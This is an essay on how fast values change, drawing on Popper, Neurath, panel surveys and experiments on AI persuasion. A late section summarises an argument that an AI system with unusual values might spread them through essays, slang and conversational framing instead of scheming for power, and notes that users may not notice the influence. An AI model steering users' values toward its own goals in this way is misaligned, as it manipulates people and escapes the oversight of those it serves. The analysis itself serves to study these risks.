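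The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic case for gradual reform in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted "piecemeal social engineering", which tackles the most urgent evils one institution at a time, with "Utopian" engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint. A small reform that fails does limited damage, and the reformers can usually see what went wrong. People who rebuild everything at once need so much power that they tend to suppress complaints, and so lose the information that would reveal their mistakes. Popper added that a later generation may not share the blueprint's ideal. He also made an argument similar to Neurath's boat, that reformers have no place to stand outside the society they want to remake, and that society has to keep working during the repairs.

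Neurath, however, did not draw Popper's conclusion from the boat. In March 1919 he took charge of a Munich office meant to bring the whole Bavarian economy under public control. He wanted a central plan that would count goods, housing and hours of work directly instead of in money. The revolution in Bavaria collapsed within weeks, and a court convicted Neurath of assisting high treason. Two years later he published the passage that allows for "only gradual reconstruction" of the ship. He may have seen no conflict, since he thought governments had already learned to plan this way during the war, so his plan would have built on existing methods.

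Popper and Neurath disagreed about how many institutions to change at once, but the piecemeal condition is about values. A government could take over every factory to serve values that most citizens had held all their lives. People could also change most of their values over a few years of conversation while every institution stayed the same. Popper's argument about tracing mistakes applies in both cases.

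### Replacing the whole ship slowly

People who never revise more than a few values at a time can still end up with none of the values they started with, just as Neurath said the ship could be entirely rebuilt. Each new value has to fit the values people hold when they adopt it, but after a while those are replacements too, so the last values may never be checked against the first.

A patient person could exploit this. Suppose each of the twenty values from the earlier example can be placed on a scale of how much obedience people owe to authority, and all twenty start at 0. The person replaces one value at a time, always the oldest, and accepts a new value only if it lies within 1 of the average of the other nineteen. Someone else chooses what to suggest to her, and always suggests the value highest on the scale that she will accept.

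The first new value is at 1. When she replaces her last original value, the other nineteen average 1.65, so she accepts a new one at 2.65, which she would have refused on the first day. After a hundred changes, her average has moved by almost 10. If the suggestions had been spread evenly across the range she accepts, it would typically have moved by only about half a unit. In both cases she applied the same test and kept nineteen of her twenty values at each change. Real values don't lie on a single scale, but the example shows why limiting each step doesn't limit the total change when one source chooses all the steps. An AI system that someone consults every day for ten years could be such a source, even if nobody intended it.

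The psychiatrist Leo Alexander, who advised the prosecution at the Nuremberg doctors' trial, described something similar in 1949. He thought Nazi medical crimes started small, when doctors accepted that some severely ill people had lives not worth living, and grew as doctors gradually extended that category to people who were merely unproductive or unwanted. Klenk and colleagues report that Baker counts Nazi medical ethics as a moral revolution, though a bad one, and they add that philosophers have mostly studied revolutions they approve of. The Nazi case is an imperfect example of slow steering, because a dictatorship was also silencing the doctors' critics, and many German doctors already had harsh views about disabled people before 1933.

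Defenders of piecemeal change can answer that slow replacement is also how societies improve. Hardly anyone in Britain today has the outlook of a typical Briton of 1700, and few people regret it. A rule against total replacement would have protected the acceptance of slavery. Defenders can add that steering works only while all the tests come from one source. The woman in the example has friends who did not get the same suggestions, and they may be alarmed by what she now believes. This answer shows that slow, total change need not be bad, but it relies on outside checks that the piecemeal condition doesn't require.

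### Continuity and justification

In the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, which Plutarch recorded, people who think the rebuilt ship is still the same one usually point to continuity, because almost all of the ship stayed as it was at each repair. The woman in the example has continuity too. She remembers every change and her reason for it, and her friends have no doubt that she is the same person. This continuity connects her present values to her earlier ones, but she needs a justification to show that those values are good and that she was right to become so obedient. A sudden convert may have little continuity but excellent reasons.

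Thomas Hobbes extended the puzzle in 1655 by imagining that someone had kept the old planks and built a second ship from them. Societies do something like this when they keep old laws, sermons and diaries, and so does a person who rereads her letters from twenty years ago. Such records can reveal a slow change that nobody noticed at the time. But they can't show whether it was an improvement, because a reader in 2026 who compares herself with an ancestor in 1700 has to judge both by somebody's values, and she will probably use her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related complaint about reflective equilibrium that the philosopher David Copp made in 1985. If people can keep revising their judgements, he argued, the standard of justification drifts with them.

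The condition does guarantee that people can test each change when they make it, but they may not do so. Philosophical Disquisitions describes Baker's account of how Americans stopped stigmatising children born outside marriage. In Britain, campaigners had argued for reform, but in the United States the stigma faded as a side effect of easier divorce, contraception and changing attitudes to sex. Most people would now call the result an improvement, although nobody had set out to test the change.

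Testing every step does not guarantee a good outcome either. Rawls allowed that people's conclusions may depend on the judgements they start from or the course their reflection takes. Two people could therefore test every change with equal care and reach very different conclusions, and at least one of them would be wrong about whatever they still disagreed on. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests judging a moral change by the process that produced it, particularly by whether people were correcting their biases and learning from experiments in living. By that standard, it counts in a change's favour that people kept most of their values in place and used them to test it, but we would also want to know who suggested it and whether anyone was free to object.

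## How fast do a society's values change without AI?

Without AI, most adults make lasting changes to very few of their opinions in any one year, and much of the change in a society's values comes from younger generations replacing older ones. This slow change is the baseline, or how values would have changed without the AI influence being measured. Anyone who claims that AI is changing values too fast has to show that values are changing faster than this, or that more of them are changing at once.

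### Changing minds and changing generations

Suppose 40% of a country's adults approve of divorce, and twenty years later 60% do. Many people may have changed their minds. Or hardly anyone did, and approval may have risen because disapproving grandparents died and approving grandchildren grew up. Sociologists call this second process generational replacement, or cohort replacement.

Generational replacement can change a society's values only so fast. If people spend about sixty years as adults, roughly one adult in sixty, or 1.7%, dies each year and a new one takes their place. When 70% of new adults hold a view that only 30% of those who died held, support rises by 1.7% of that 40-point gap, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. Even if every new adult held the view and everyone who died had rejected it, support would rise by only 1.7 points a year. When opinion moves faster than 1.7 points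 a year, some people must have changed their minds.

A society could replace most of its values as new generations replace old ones, even if no adult revised any. Children acquire most of their values within fifteen years or so and have no older set of their own to test them against. But they learn these values from parents and teachers who mostly keep their own, so the older generations act as the intact part of Neurath's boat for as long as young people listen to them.

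### Asking the same adults again

Researchers study whether adults change their minds by interviewing the same people repeatedly, a method called a panel. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analysed 183 items from the General Social Survey on subjects such as abortion, race, free speech, trust and churchgoing. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey followed three groups of American adults, interviewing each group three times, two years apart.

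Someone who gives a new answer may have changed her mind, or she may have misread the question. The third interview helps to separate the two. Kiley and Vaisey predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable the answers are. If people have settled views and their answers only vary around them, the first and second answers predict the third equally well, so φ is 0.5. If people's views undergo lasting changes, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and φ rises towards 1.

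Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change in 75 of the items, about 40%, including many of the questions on abortion, race and gender. For most of the others the evidence was weak. For example, 2,259 people answered in all three interviews whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, and 257 of them switched between the first interview and the second. If none of them had changed their minds for good, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference, 18, as the number who changed for good, which is less than 1% of the sample.

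This estimate is probably too low, because the people who really changed are also part of the expected 129. If all of those people repeated the new answer and half of the wobblers did, about 37 people really changed, or 1.6%. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change on most items, and no item exceeded 5%. The true figures may be about double, which is still low.

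Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated their analysis with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, testing each group separately. Of the 536 tests, settled views fitted the data better in 71%, lasting change fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three items, none of them a value, showed lasting change in every group: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars.

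Four years is a short time, however. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used panels that ran for up to 36 years and found lasting but small changes on 297 of 428 items. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, puts the average change he found at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. For men's heights, that would be a change of half a centimetre. The paper's analysis of 609 items from five countries also found that change was common but small compared with the stable differences between people.

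These methods could miss some kinds of AI influence. If every adult moved the same distance in the same direction, the shift would change α but not φ, so researchers would have to look for it in the averages. Vaisey and Kiley did check the averages, and a model with no lasting individual change and no shift in the average fit acceptably in 83% of their tests. The General Social Survey also only includes people aged 18 and over, so if AI mainly influences children, a panel of adults won't show it for years.

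### Inglehart and the World Values Survey

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart predicted in 1971 that generational replacement would transform Western values. He reasoned that people care most about whatever was scarce when they were young, and that their basic priorities change little in adulthood. Europeans who had grown up with war and hunger would keep putting order and stable prices first, while their children would care more about free speech and having a say. He called the two outlooks materialist and postmaterialist. In surveys of six Western European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among people over 65, but the two groups were about equal among the youngest adults. By 2006 the two groups were roughly equal in the whole population, as he had expected. Current events also affect the results, because one of the four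 options in Inglehart's measure is fighting rising prices, which people choose more often when inflation is high.

Inglehart later helped to build the World Values Survey, which has covered about a hundred countries since 1981. In *World Value Drift*, the economist Robin Hanson summarises an analysis of 40 of its questions in 76 countries. The countries' values diverged over four decades, most of all on homosexuality, euthanasia and whether children should be obedient. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in their first survey to 18% in their latest, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Another analysis, *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, also finds divergence on moral questions such as homosexuality and abortion, but convergence on the qualities that parents want in children. Whether countries converge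 therefore depends on the value, and the two analyses seem to conflict on obedience.

The more useful measure for the piecemeal condition is how far all of a country's values move together. *Cultural Churn* measures this for 71 countries between 1989 and 2022, using a statistic adapted from genetics. The statistic is 0 when two surveys of a country give the same spread of answers and 1 when the answers don't overlap at all. According to the *Supporting Information for Cultural Churn*, the average change from one survey to the next was 0.004 in Canada, 0.014 in the United States and 0.031 in China. Latvia's score was 0.081 in the 1990s, after it left the Soviet Union. In some countries, the change over several years was as large as the difference between two nations. But Latvians had also become freer to say what they thought, so it is hard to tell from surveys how much their values changed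 and how much they were just answering more openly.

### A fast case: same-sex marriage

In 1996, 27% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the law should recognise same-sex marriages. Support was 42% in 2004, 53% in 2011, 60% in 2015 and 71% in 2022. The rise from 1996 to 2015 averaged 1.7 points a year. Generational replacement alone could have produced a rise that fast only if everyone reaching adulthood was in favour and everyone dying was against. The real gap between generations was much smaller, so many adults must have changed their minds.

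The panel data are consistent with this, since all six of the gay-rights items that Kiley and Vaisey studied showed lasting change among individuals. Support for legal marijuana also grew in those years, but they attribute that mainly to generational replacement. They think gay rights were different because the issue was constantly in the news and leading politicians, including President Obama, changed their positions. Inglehart's explanation in 2018 was that replacement works slowly until people notice that a new norm has become the majority view, after which the wish to conform speeds up change instead of holding it back.

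Support for same-sex marriage rose quickly, by 44 percentage points in the 26 years to 2022, but the rise had a precedent. Approval of marriage between black and white Americans rose by the same amount, from 20% to 64%, in the 29 years from 1968 to 1997.

Some related attitudes moved with it and others did not. Gallup also asked Americans which of these things were morally acceptable:

| | 2001 | 2015 |
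| --- | --- | --- |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 40% | 63% |
| Sex between an unmarried man and woman | 53% | 68% |
| Divorce | 59% | 71% |
| Abortion | 42% | 45% |
| The death penalty | 63% | 60% |
| Married people having an affair | 7% | 8% |

Americans became more tolerant of sex between unmarried adults and of divorce, but almost all still condemned adultery. Gay couples were therefore asking to join an institution whose central promise, fidelity, still had wide support, and campaigners increasingly talked about love and commitment. Americans could judge same-sex marriage by their existing ideas of what marriage is for. American values as a whole also hardly changed. The country's lowest churn score, 0.008, covers roughly 2006 to 2011, when support for same-sex marriage first passed half.

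The change may not be finished. Overall support slipped to 68% in 2025, and among Republicans it fell from 55% in 2022 to 41%.

### How many values are open at once?

The panel figures allow a rough estimate of how many values a person has open at once. If 2% of people make a lasting change on any given item every two years, a figure that allows for the likely undercount, the average person makes fewer than four lasting changes across the 183 items in that time, or just under two a year. If a changed value takes three years to settle, as in the earlier example, she has five or six items open at a time, about 3% of the total. The pace would have to be about seventeen times as fast for half of them to be open. With a settling time of twenty years, though, a fifth would already be open.

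These are averages, and some people change far more than others. A person who leaves a church or a marriage may revise thirty opinions in a year while her neighbours revise none. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting changes in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative only among respondents aged 30 or under. After 30, people seemed to change their party to suit their outlook more often than they changed their outlook to suit their party. This is roughly what the piecemeal condition calls for, since the less central commitment changes while the more central one stays in place.

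Kiley and Vaisey also point out that public attention is limited, so in any one period, views on only a few issues can change as quickly as views on gay rights did. That limit may not apply to AI systems, because people can discuss any number of subjects with them in private.

Values that stay in place may provide fewer separate tests than their number suggests. In the analysis Hanson summarises, one factor accounted for 65% of the variation across the 40 questions, and it was closely tied to whether people put individual freedom above obedience to the group. If most of a country's answers depend on that preference, a change in it could change many of them at once.

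Survey answers are also imperfect measures of values. An American who came to support same-sex marriage may have changed her answer without changing her underlying value, by applying the same belief in fairness to more people. Values can also change while answers stay the same, as when people keep saying that family matters most but come to mean something else by "family". Surveys rarely record which values people use to test their other values, so they could miss the loss of a habit such as listening to objections.

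### Does culture already drift too fast?

Hanson thinks values were already changing too fast before AI. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), he argues that our norms change rapidly and that reason is not the main cause. On The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he calls the rate of change "pretty unprecedented" and says it should scare us.

Hanson's argument comes from evolution. For most of history there were many small cultures, and those with harmful norms tended to shrink or disappear. As *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises his view, there are now far fewer distinct cultures, activism and contests for status push norms in new directions, and wealth and peace keep badly adapted cultures alive. Harmful changes can then build up, as harmful mutations do in a species when natural selection no longer removes them. He sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom.

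On Hanson's view, the test of a norm is whether the cultures that hold it outlast the others. That takes centuries, so almost any modern pace of change would be too fast. But survival is a poor test of whether a value is good, since slaveholding societies lasted for thousands of years. People can also compare a new value with their old ones in much less time than it takes a culture to die out. Hanson can reply that they often don't make the comparison, and the American stigma against children born outside marriage did fade without much argument. Same-sex marriage is a poor example for him, because Americans argued about it for two decades in courts, churches and families.

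The World Values Survey results that Hanson summarises also count against part of his case, since they show national values moving apart. He could answer that most of the merging happened before 1981, or that it happened among elites, whom national surveys barely sample. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* doubts his forecast that insular, fertile groups such as the Amish will eventually dominate, because much could change in a century and the Amish may themselves become more liberal. Birth rates have also fallen for reasons other than drift, including lower child mortality and better-paid work for women, which have affected countries as different as Japan and Italy.

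No one can show that the present rate of value change is unprecedented, because regular opinion polling began only in the 1930s. England changed its official religion four times between 1534 and 1559, but we have no surveys showing how many other values changed with it.

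## How many values can AI shift at once, and for how long?

Experiments since 2023 have repeatedly shown that a few minutes of conversation with an AI system can change what people say about a moral or political question. Threatening the coherence of people's values would take more. AI would have to change values as well as opinions, since a voter can change her mind about a tax and still care about the same things. It would have to change many of a person's values before the earlier changes had settled. The changes would also have to last, because a person who regains a value by the evening can use it to judge other values the next day. A whole society would be at risk only if people also moved in the same direction, so that they could no longer check one another. Most of the experiments below show part of this, but none shows all of it at once.

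### A chatbot that argues about right and wrong

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one act, a manager promoted a relative who was bad at her job, and in another, a teacher hit a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to shift the rating without disclosing that aim. For the other four, a different chatbot made small talk, for example about cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

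The first rating decided the direction of the push. If it was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for a stricter view, and at exactly 5 it chose at random. All 47 had at least one rating that the chatbot pushed down, but only 26 also had one that it pushed up. The average ratings were:

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
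| Pushed stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed more lenient (the same 26) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Small talk only (the same 26) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Pushed more lenient (all 47) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk only (all 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Neither effect faded. Teng and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which people who had conformed to other people's opinions drifted back within three days. They suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than ordinary social influence.

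However, regression to the mean is a problem for this design. People's ratings vary a little from day to day. Someone who would usually give the teacher a 5 might give him a 3 when she is distracted, and her next rating will probably be nearer 5 whether or not anybody talks to her. The chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, which is the way they would tend to drift anyway. The steady averages for small talk don't rule out this drift, because falls in high ratings may have cancelled out rises in low ones.

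Teng and colleagues replied by splitting the small-talk ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Over the five minutes of conversation, ratings changed when the chatbot argued but not in the matching small-talk groups, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the high small-talk ratings fell, as expected from regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered held steady. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two groups narrowed. They don't report the comparison that matters, between the first and last ratings, for the matched groups. Some of the two-week effect may well be real, but these results can't show how much.

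Both pushes were also towards the middle of the scale, so a conversation that only made people less sure of their first answer could have had the same result. Choosing the direction at random for each act would have dealt with this problem and with regression to the mean.

Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and these ratings hardly changed. The lenient push had no significant effect on them, and the stricter push had one only at the two-week follow-up. Someone who really came to think an act less wrong would usually want to punish it less, so the chatbot may have changed participants' answers to one question and little else. Even if it did change their moral judgements, those judgements concerned four particular acts, and nobody tested whether participants' principles, for example about favouritism, had changed too.

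### Values or only opinions?

Researchers have to measure values directly to find out whether a conversation changes them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults a standard questionnaire in which people say how much they resemble short portraits of others. It covers nineteen values in four broad groups: openness to change, self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), conservation (such as tradition and security) and self-transcendence (mainly concern for others). In each of three tasks, participants advised a stranger with a real dilemma, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner likes the city they live in now. Participants answered a third of the questionnaire after each task.

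Before writing their second piece of advice, three-quarters of the participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think and not to recommend anything, without naming any values. The other participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the same dilemma. Compared with them, those who talked to a model moved towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third task, which took about six minutes and involved no AI.

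Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. Concern for others fell only in relative terms, because people rated it about the same as before but rated other things higher. The questionnaire covered nineteen values, but only one broad group of them clearly shifted. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time to think could explain part of the effect.

A shift that disappears within minutes is harmless for someone who consults an AI system once a year, but it can matter for someone who consults one often. Suppose that Anna, from the earlier example, discusses every hard decision with an AI system. She would make each decision while her priorities were a little more self-interested than usual, even if they went back to normal every evening. Her other values would still be there, but they would have less weight when she needed them as tests, so she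 would be safer waiting until the next day to decide.

In some experiments, chatbots appeal to values to change a decision, which is different from changing the values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 people whether to alter American defence spending. Participants who talked with a chatbot that framed the choice in terms of particular values changed their budgets significantly, compared with those who talked with a neutral one. They may have applied values they already held, as the British did when abolitionists asked them to treat slaves as brothers.

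Behaviour doesn't settle whether AI has changed someone's values either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on actions. AI mostly changed the attitudes of people who had not supported the cause and the actions of people who already did. When AI persuades someone to sign a petition, it may therefore only be getting them to act on a value they already held.

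### How long persuasion lasts

Early evidence suggested that the effects of AI persuasion could last. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had endorsed by about 20% on average, and that the effect had not faded two months later. But conspiracy theories make factual claims, which evidence can refute, so the result may not apply to values.

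The longest follow-up so far, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), is less dramatic. The study compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a partner who argued for it, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. Of the people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system.

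The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more, and faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. A typical conversation with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable claims, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. A person who reads 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't compare many of them with what she already believes, which makes such a conversation a bad way to test a new view.

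In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI had increased gifts to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, but the researchers found no remaining effect when they offered people a new bonus four and a half months later.

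Most of the change therefore disappeared, but the 1.9 points that remained may not be trivial. If answers on such a scale have a standard deviation of 27 points, which is plausible, 1.9 points is 0.07 standard deviations, about as much as people typically changed in ten years in the long-running panels that Lersch studied. That is a lot for one conversation, although it concerns a single policy that the researchers had told the AI to argue for.

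People also talk with AI systems more than once. Suppose the 12.9-point shift shrinks by the same proportion each month, reaching 1.9 points after ten months, and someone has an equally persuasive conversation on the same subject every month. If the effects simply added up, her views would eventually be about 74 points from where they started, measured just after each conversation. Most people couldn't move that far because they would reach the end of the scale first, and arguments also lose force when people have heard them before. But the single conversations that researchers have measured may be a poor guide to years of daily use, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future work.

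### Several subjects in one person

AI systems can argue effectively about a very wide range of subjects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to persuade made it up to 27% more persuasive, but both also made it less accurate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes another 2025 experiment, in which six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. Although AI systems can change minds on about 700 issues, they have not changed any one person's mind on all of them.

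The 2026 experiments come a little closer to testing breadth. People in the policy experiments averaged about four conversations each, usually on different issues. Many of them probably shifted their views on more than one policy, but the published effects are averages per conversation, so they don't show on how many issues any one person shifted.

Time would not be much of an obstacle. A 14-minute conversation about each of the 183 survey items that Kiley and Vaisey studied would take 43 hours, or seven minutes a day for a year. But few people would sit through 183 arguments, and if each left a lasting shift of only two points out of a hundred, hardly any of those values would be open to question.

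AI might not have to discuss every value separately if a change in one spread to others. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that people who lost confidence in one conspiracy theory also came to believe unrelated ones a little less. Those theories probably all draw on distrust of official accounts, which works like a central value. In Hong Kong, by contrast, changed judgements about an act hardly spread to judgements about how to punish it. The clearest spillover was in AI agents, not people. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) found that strengthening a belief that an agent had treated as important also strengthened a related belief, while an unimportant belief changed little.

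Spillover isn't always bad for coherence. If Anna decides that favouritism at work is harmless, she ought to rethink how she judges a manager who practises it, and this second change may only show that she is thinking the issue through. Spillover becomes dangerous when it changes the values people would have used to notice a mistake. To tell the two kinds of spillover apart, researchers could persuade people on one issue, then give them the whole questionnaire that Rahman and colleagues used, both immediately and a month later.

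### Do AI systems push people in the same direction?

Deliberate persuasion need not move a society in any one direction. The experiment with the pro-Harris chatbot also tested a pro-Trump one, and rival campaigns would presumably each use their own. Everyday use is more likely to move people in a common direction, if AI systems have leanings that nobody asked for.

Experiments with writing assistants show how such a leaning could spread. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they shared its opinion.

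*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, describes two larger experiments of this kind with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, by about half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. The same article reports that the shift occurred even among people who did not accept the suggested text, and that most users noticed no bias. Warning participants about the bias did not prevent the shift, as Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* notes. Warnings may work better when a chatbot argues openly. In *A light-touch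 AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), they reduced persuasion across two experiments with 3,208 people.

In all the writing experiments, the researchers introduced the bias themselves. Ordinary systems also have leanings, which they seem to share. *IssueBench* (2025) presents a test with 2.49 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues. The models tended to lean the same way, and on a subset of 20 issues all of them were closer to the views of Democratic voters than Republican voters. These leanings can influence readers even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted people's social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports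 that this can happen even when the summaries are accurate.

Rahman and colleagues also found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted people's priorities towards personal interests, by similar amounts. Yet people's rankings of their values did not become detectably more alike. People can all shift in the same direction and still differ from one another as much as before. By the third task, however, people who had talked with AI differed less from one another than the readers did in how strongly they preferred some values to others, partly because the readers had grown less alike.

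The evidence that AI makes writing more alike is stronger. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three AI models revise 86 student essays from 2021 using a human expert's comments. The models changed the essays' meaning much more than the students' own revisions had, and all in a similar direction, while the students' changes had varied in direction. In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common among heavy AI users. But the participants chose how much to use the AI, so those with no firm opinion may have relied on it most.

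A review article, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), argues that people who use models to write and think will absorb the common patterns the models favour. Values may change even without this absorption. Abdulhai and colleagues also examined reviews of papers submitted to a leading AI conference, and found that 21% of the reviews were largely or wholly AI-written. These reviews gave less weight to clarity and to the importance of the research, and scored papers a point higher on average. A field's criteria for good research are among its values, and these began to shift because reviewers had AI write their reviews, whether or not any reviewers had changed their minds.

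Several of these shifts were towards the middle, including those from the two pushes in Hong Kong and the neutral essays about money. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* bases the finding in its title on an experiment with GPT-4 and 1,968 people. In a computer simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a chatbot instructed to be neutral pulled a group's opinions away from the extremes.

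Weaker convictions would make people worse at detecting bad new values, even if they might also make society more pleasant to live in. In the earlier example with twenty values, a bad new value passed with a probability of 0.17 when three were new. Suppose AI made people less sure of everything and halved each unrevised value's chance of exposing the bad one, from 0.1 to 0.05. The probability of passing would rise to 0.42, which is higher than if ten values were new and convictions were as strong as before. A survey that recorded only which side people were on would miss this change, because nobody would have abandoned any of the other seventeen values.

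### What 1.2 billion users add

OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. At that scale, even a small effect matters if it has the same direction for everyone, because it moves the average, whereas changes in random directions would mostly cancel out. A shared shift also weakens the outside checks on each person, because her friends are drifting the same way.

AI systems may not need to know much about their users to have this effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the evidence on personalised arguments as mixed, and in the experiments on 707 issues, personalisation added little. If the same facts persuade most people, one system can influence many of them without tailoring its arguments to each person.

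Reach also makes it easier for AI systems to learn from people whom earlier systems influenced. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports an experiment that shows one step of this loop. People judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a biased AI system. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. If a developer trained the next system on those revised answers, it would inherit some of the bias. However, people may give up a guess about a photograph much more easily than a value.

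But we can't tell from the number of users how many values change in each of them. A song that a billion people hear may influence one attitude or none, and many people use AI systems mainly to write emails or fix computer code. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants were paid volunteers who gave the conversation sustained attention, which is hard to reproduce in ordinary life. They add that the influence of digital content usually depends more on how many people see it than on how persuasive it is. With enough reach, AI that shifts one value in each user could shift that value across a whole society, but wider reach wouldn't increase the number of values that shift.

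### Changing values without taking control

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Partial value takeover without world takeover* that an AI system with unusual values might do better by promoting them straight away than by hiding its aims until it is strong enough to seize power. People who worry about AI often imagine the second strategy. To promote its values, the system could write essays and make videos. If it talked with billions of people every day, it could also take its values for granted in conversation, or imply that successful people share them.

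Grace's example is a system whose goal is for things to have red vertical stripes near the letter X. It might design an appealing flag or invent a slang word that spreads the pattern. Similarly, if Grace herself liked something odd, she says she would do better to write a blog post about it than to keep quiet and try to gain power. She also thinks partial success is worth having. A system that controlled 1% of the world might expect to get about 1% of the future, with far better odds than if it bet everything on total control.

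Grace says she hasn't thought this through, and most of her examples are peripheral to what people care about. Tastes in moustaches, opera and family size have changed a great deal, while deeper values may have changed much less. If red stripes became fashionable, people would still value honesty and kindness and could judge the fashion by those values. One reader replied that an AI system might aim for something more totalising, such as everyone spending all their time making stripes. That would be much worse, but it would conflict with nearly everything else people value, so they would have many reasons to resist it.

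Grace's argument doesn't depend on many values changing at once. A system could promote one value at a time, as in the earlier example of the woman who gradually became obedient, and each step could satisfy the piecemeal condition. She expects this strategy to be more visible than secret scheming. But in the writing-assistant experiments, most people with a biased assistant noticed nothing, which suggests that individual users would often miss it. Researchers have a better chance of detecting it because they can ask a system the same question thousands of times and measure which way it leans, as *IssueBench* does.

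## What goes wrong if AI makes values change too slowly?

If AI makes values change too slowly, people may keep living by values that no longer suit their circumstances, or that they would give up if they reconsidered them. This could happen because language models learn from text and ratings that people produced before the models were released. A chatbot trained in 1955 on American newspapers and medical journals would probably have told a gay man who asked for advice to see a psychiatrist, since the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. If millions of Americans had kept consulting that chatbot for forty years, support for same-sex marriage might have grown much more slowly than it did.

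The extreme case is value lock-in, in which a society stops revising its values in response to new reasons or circumstances. Such a society would keep most of its values in place, as the piecemeal condition requires, but it wouldn't revise the rest.

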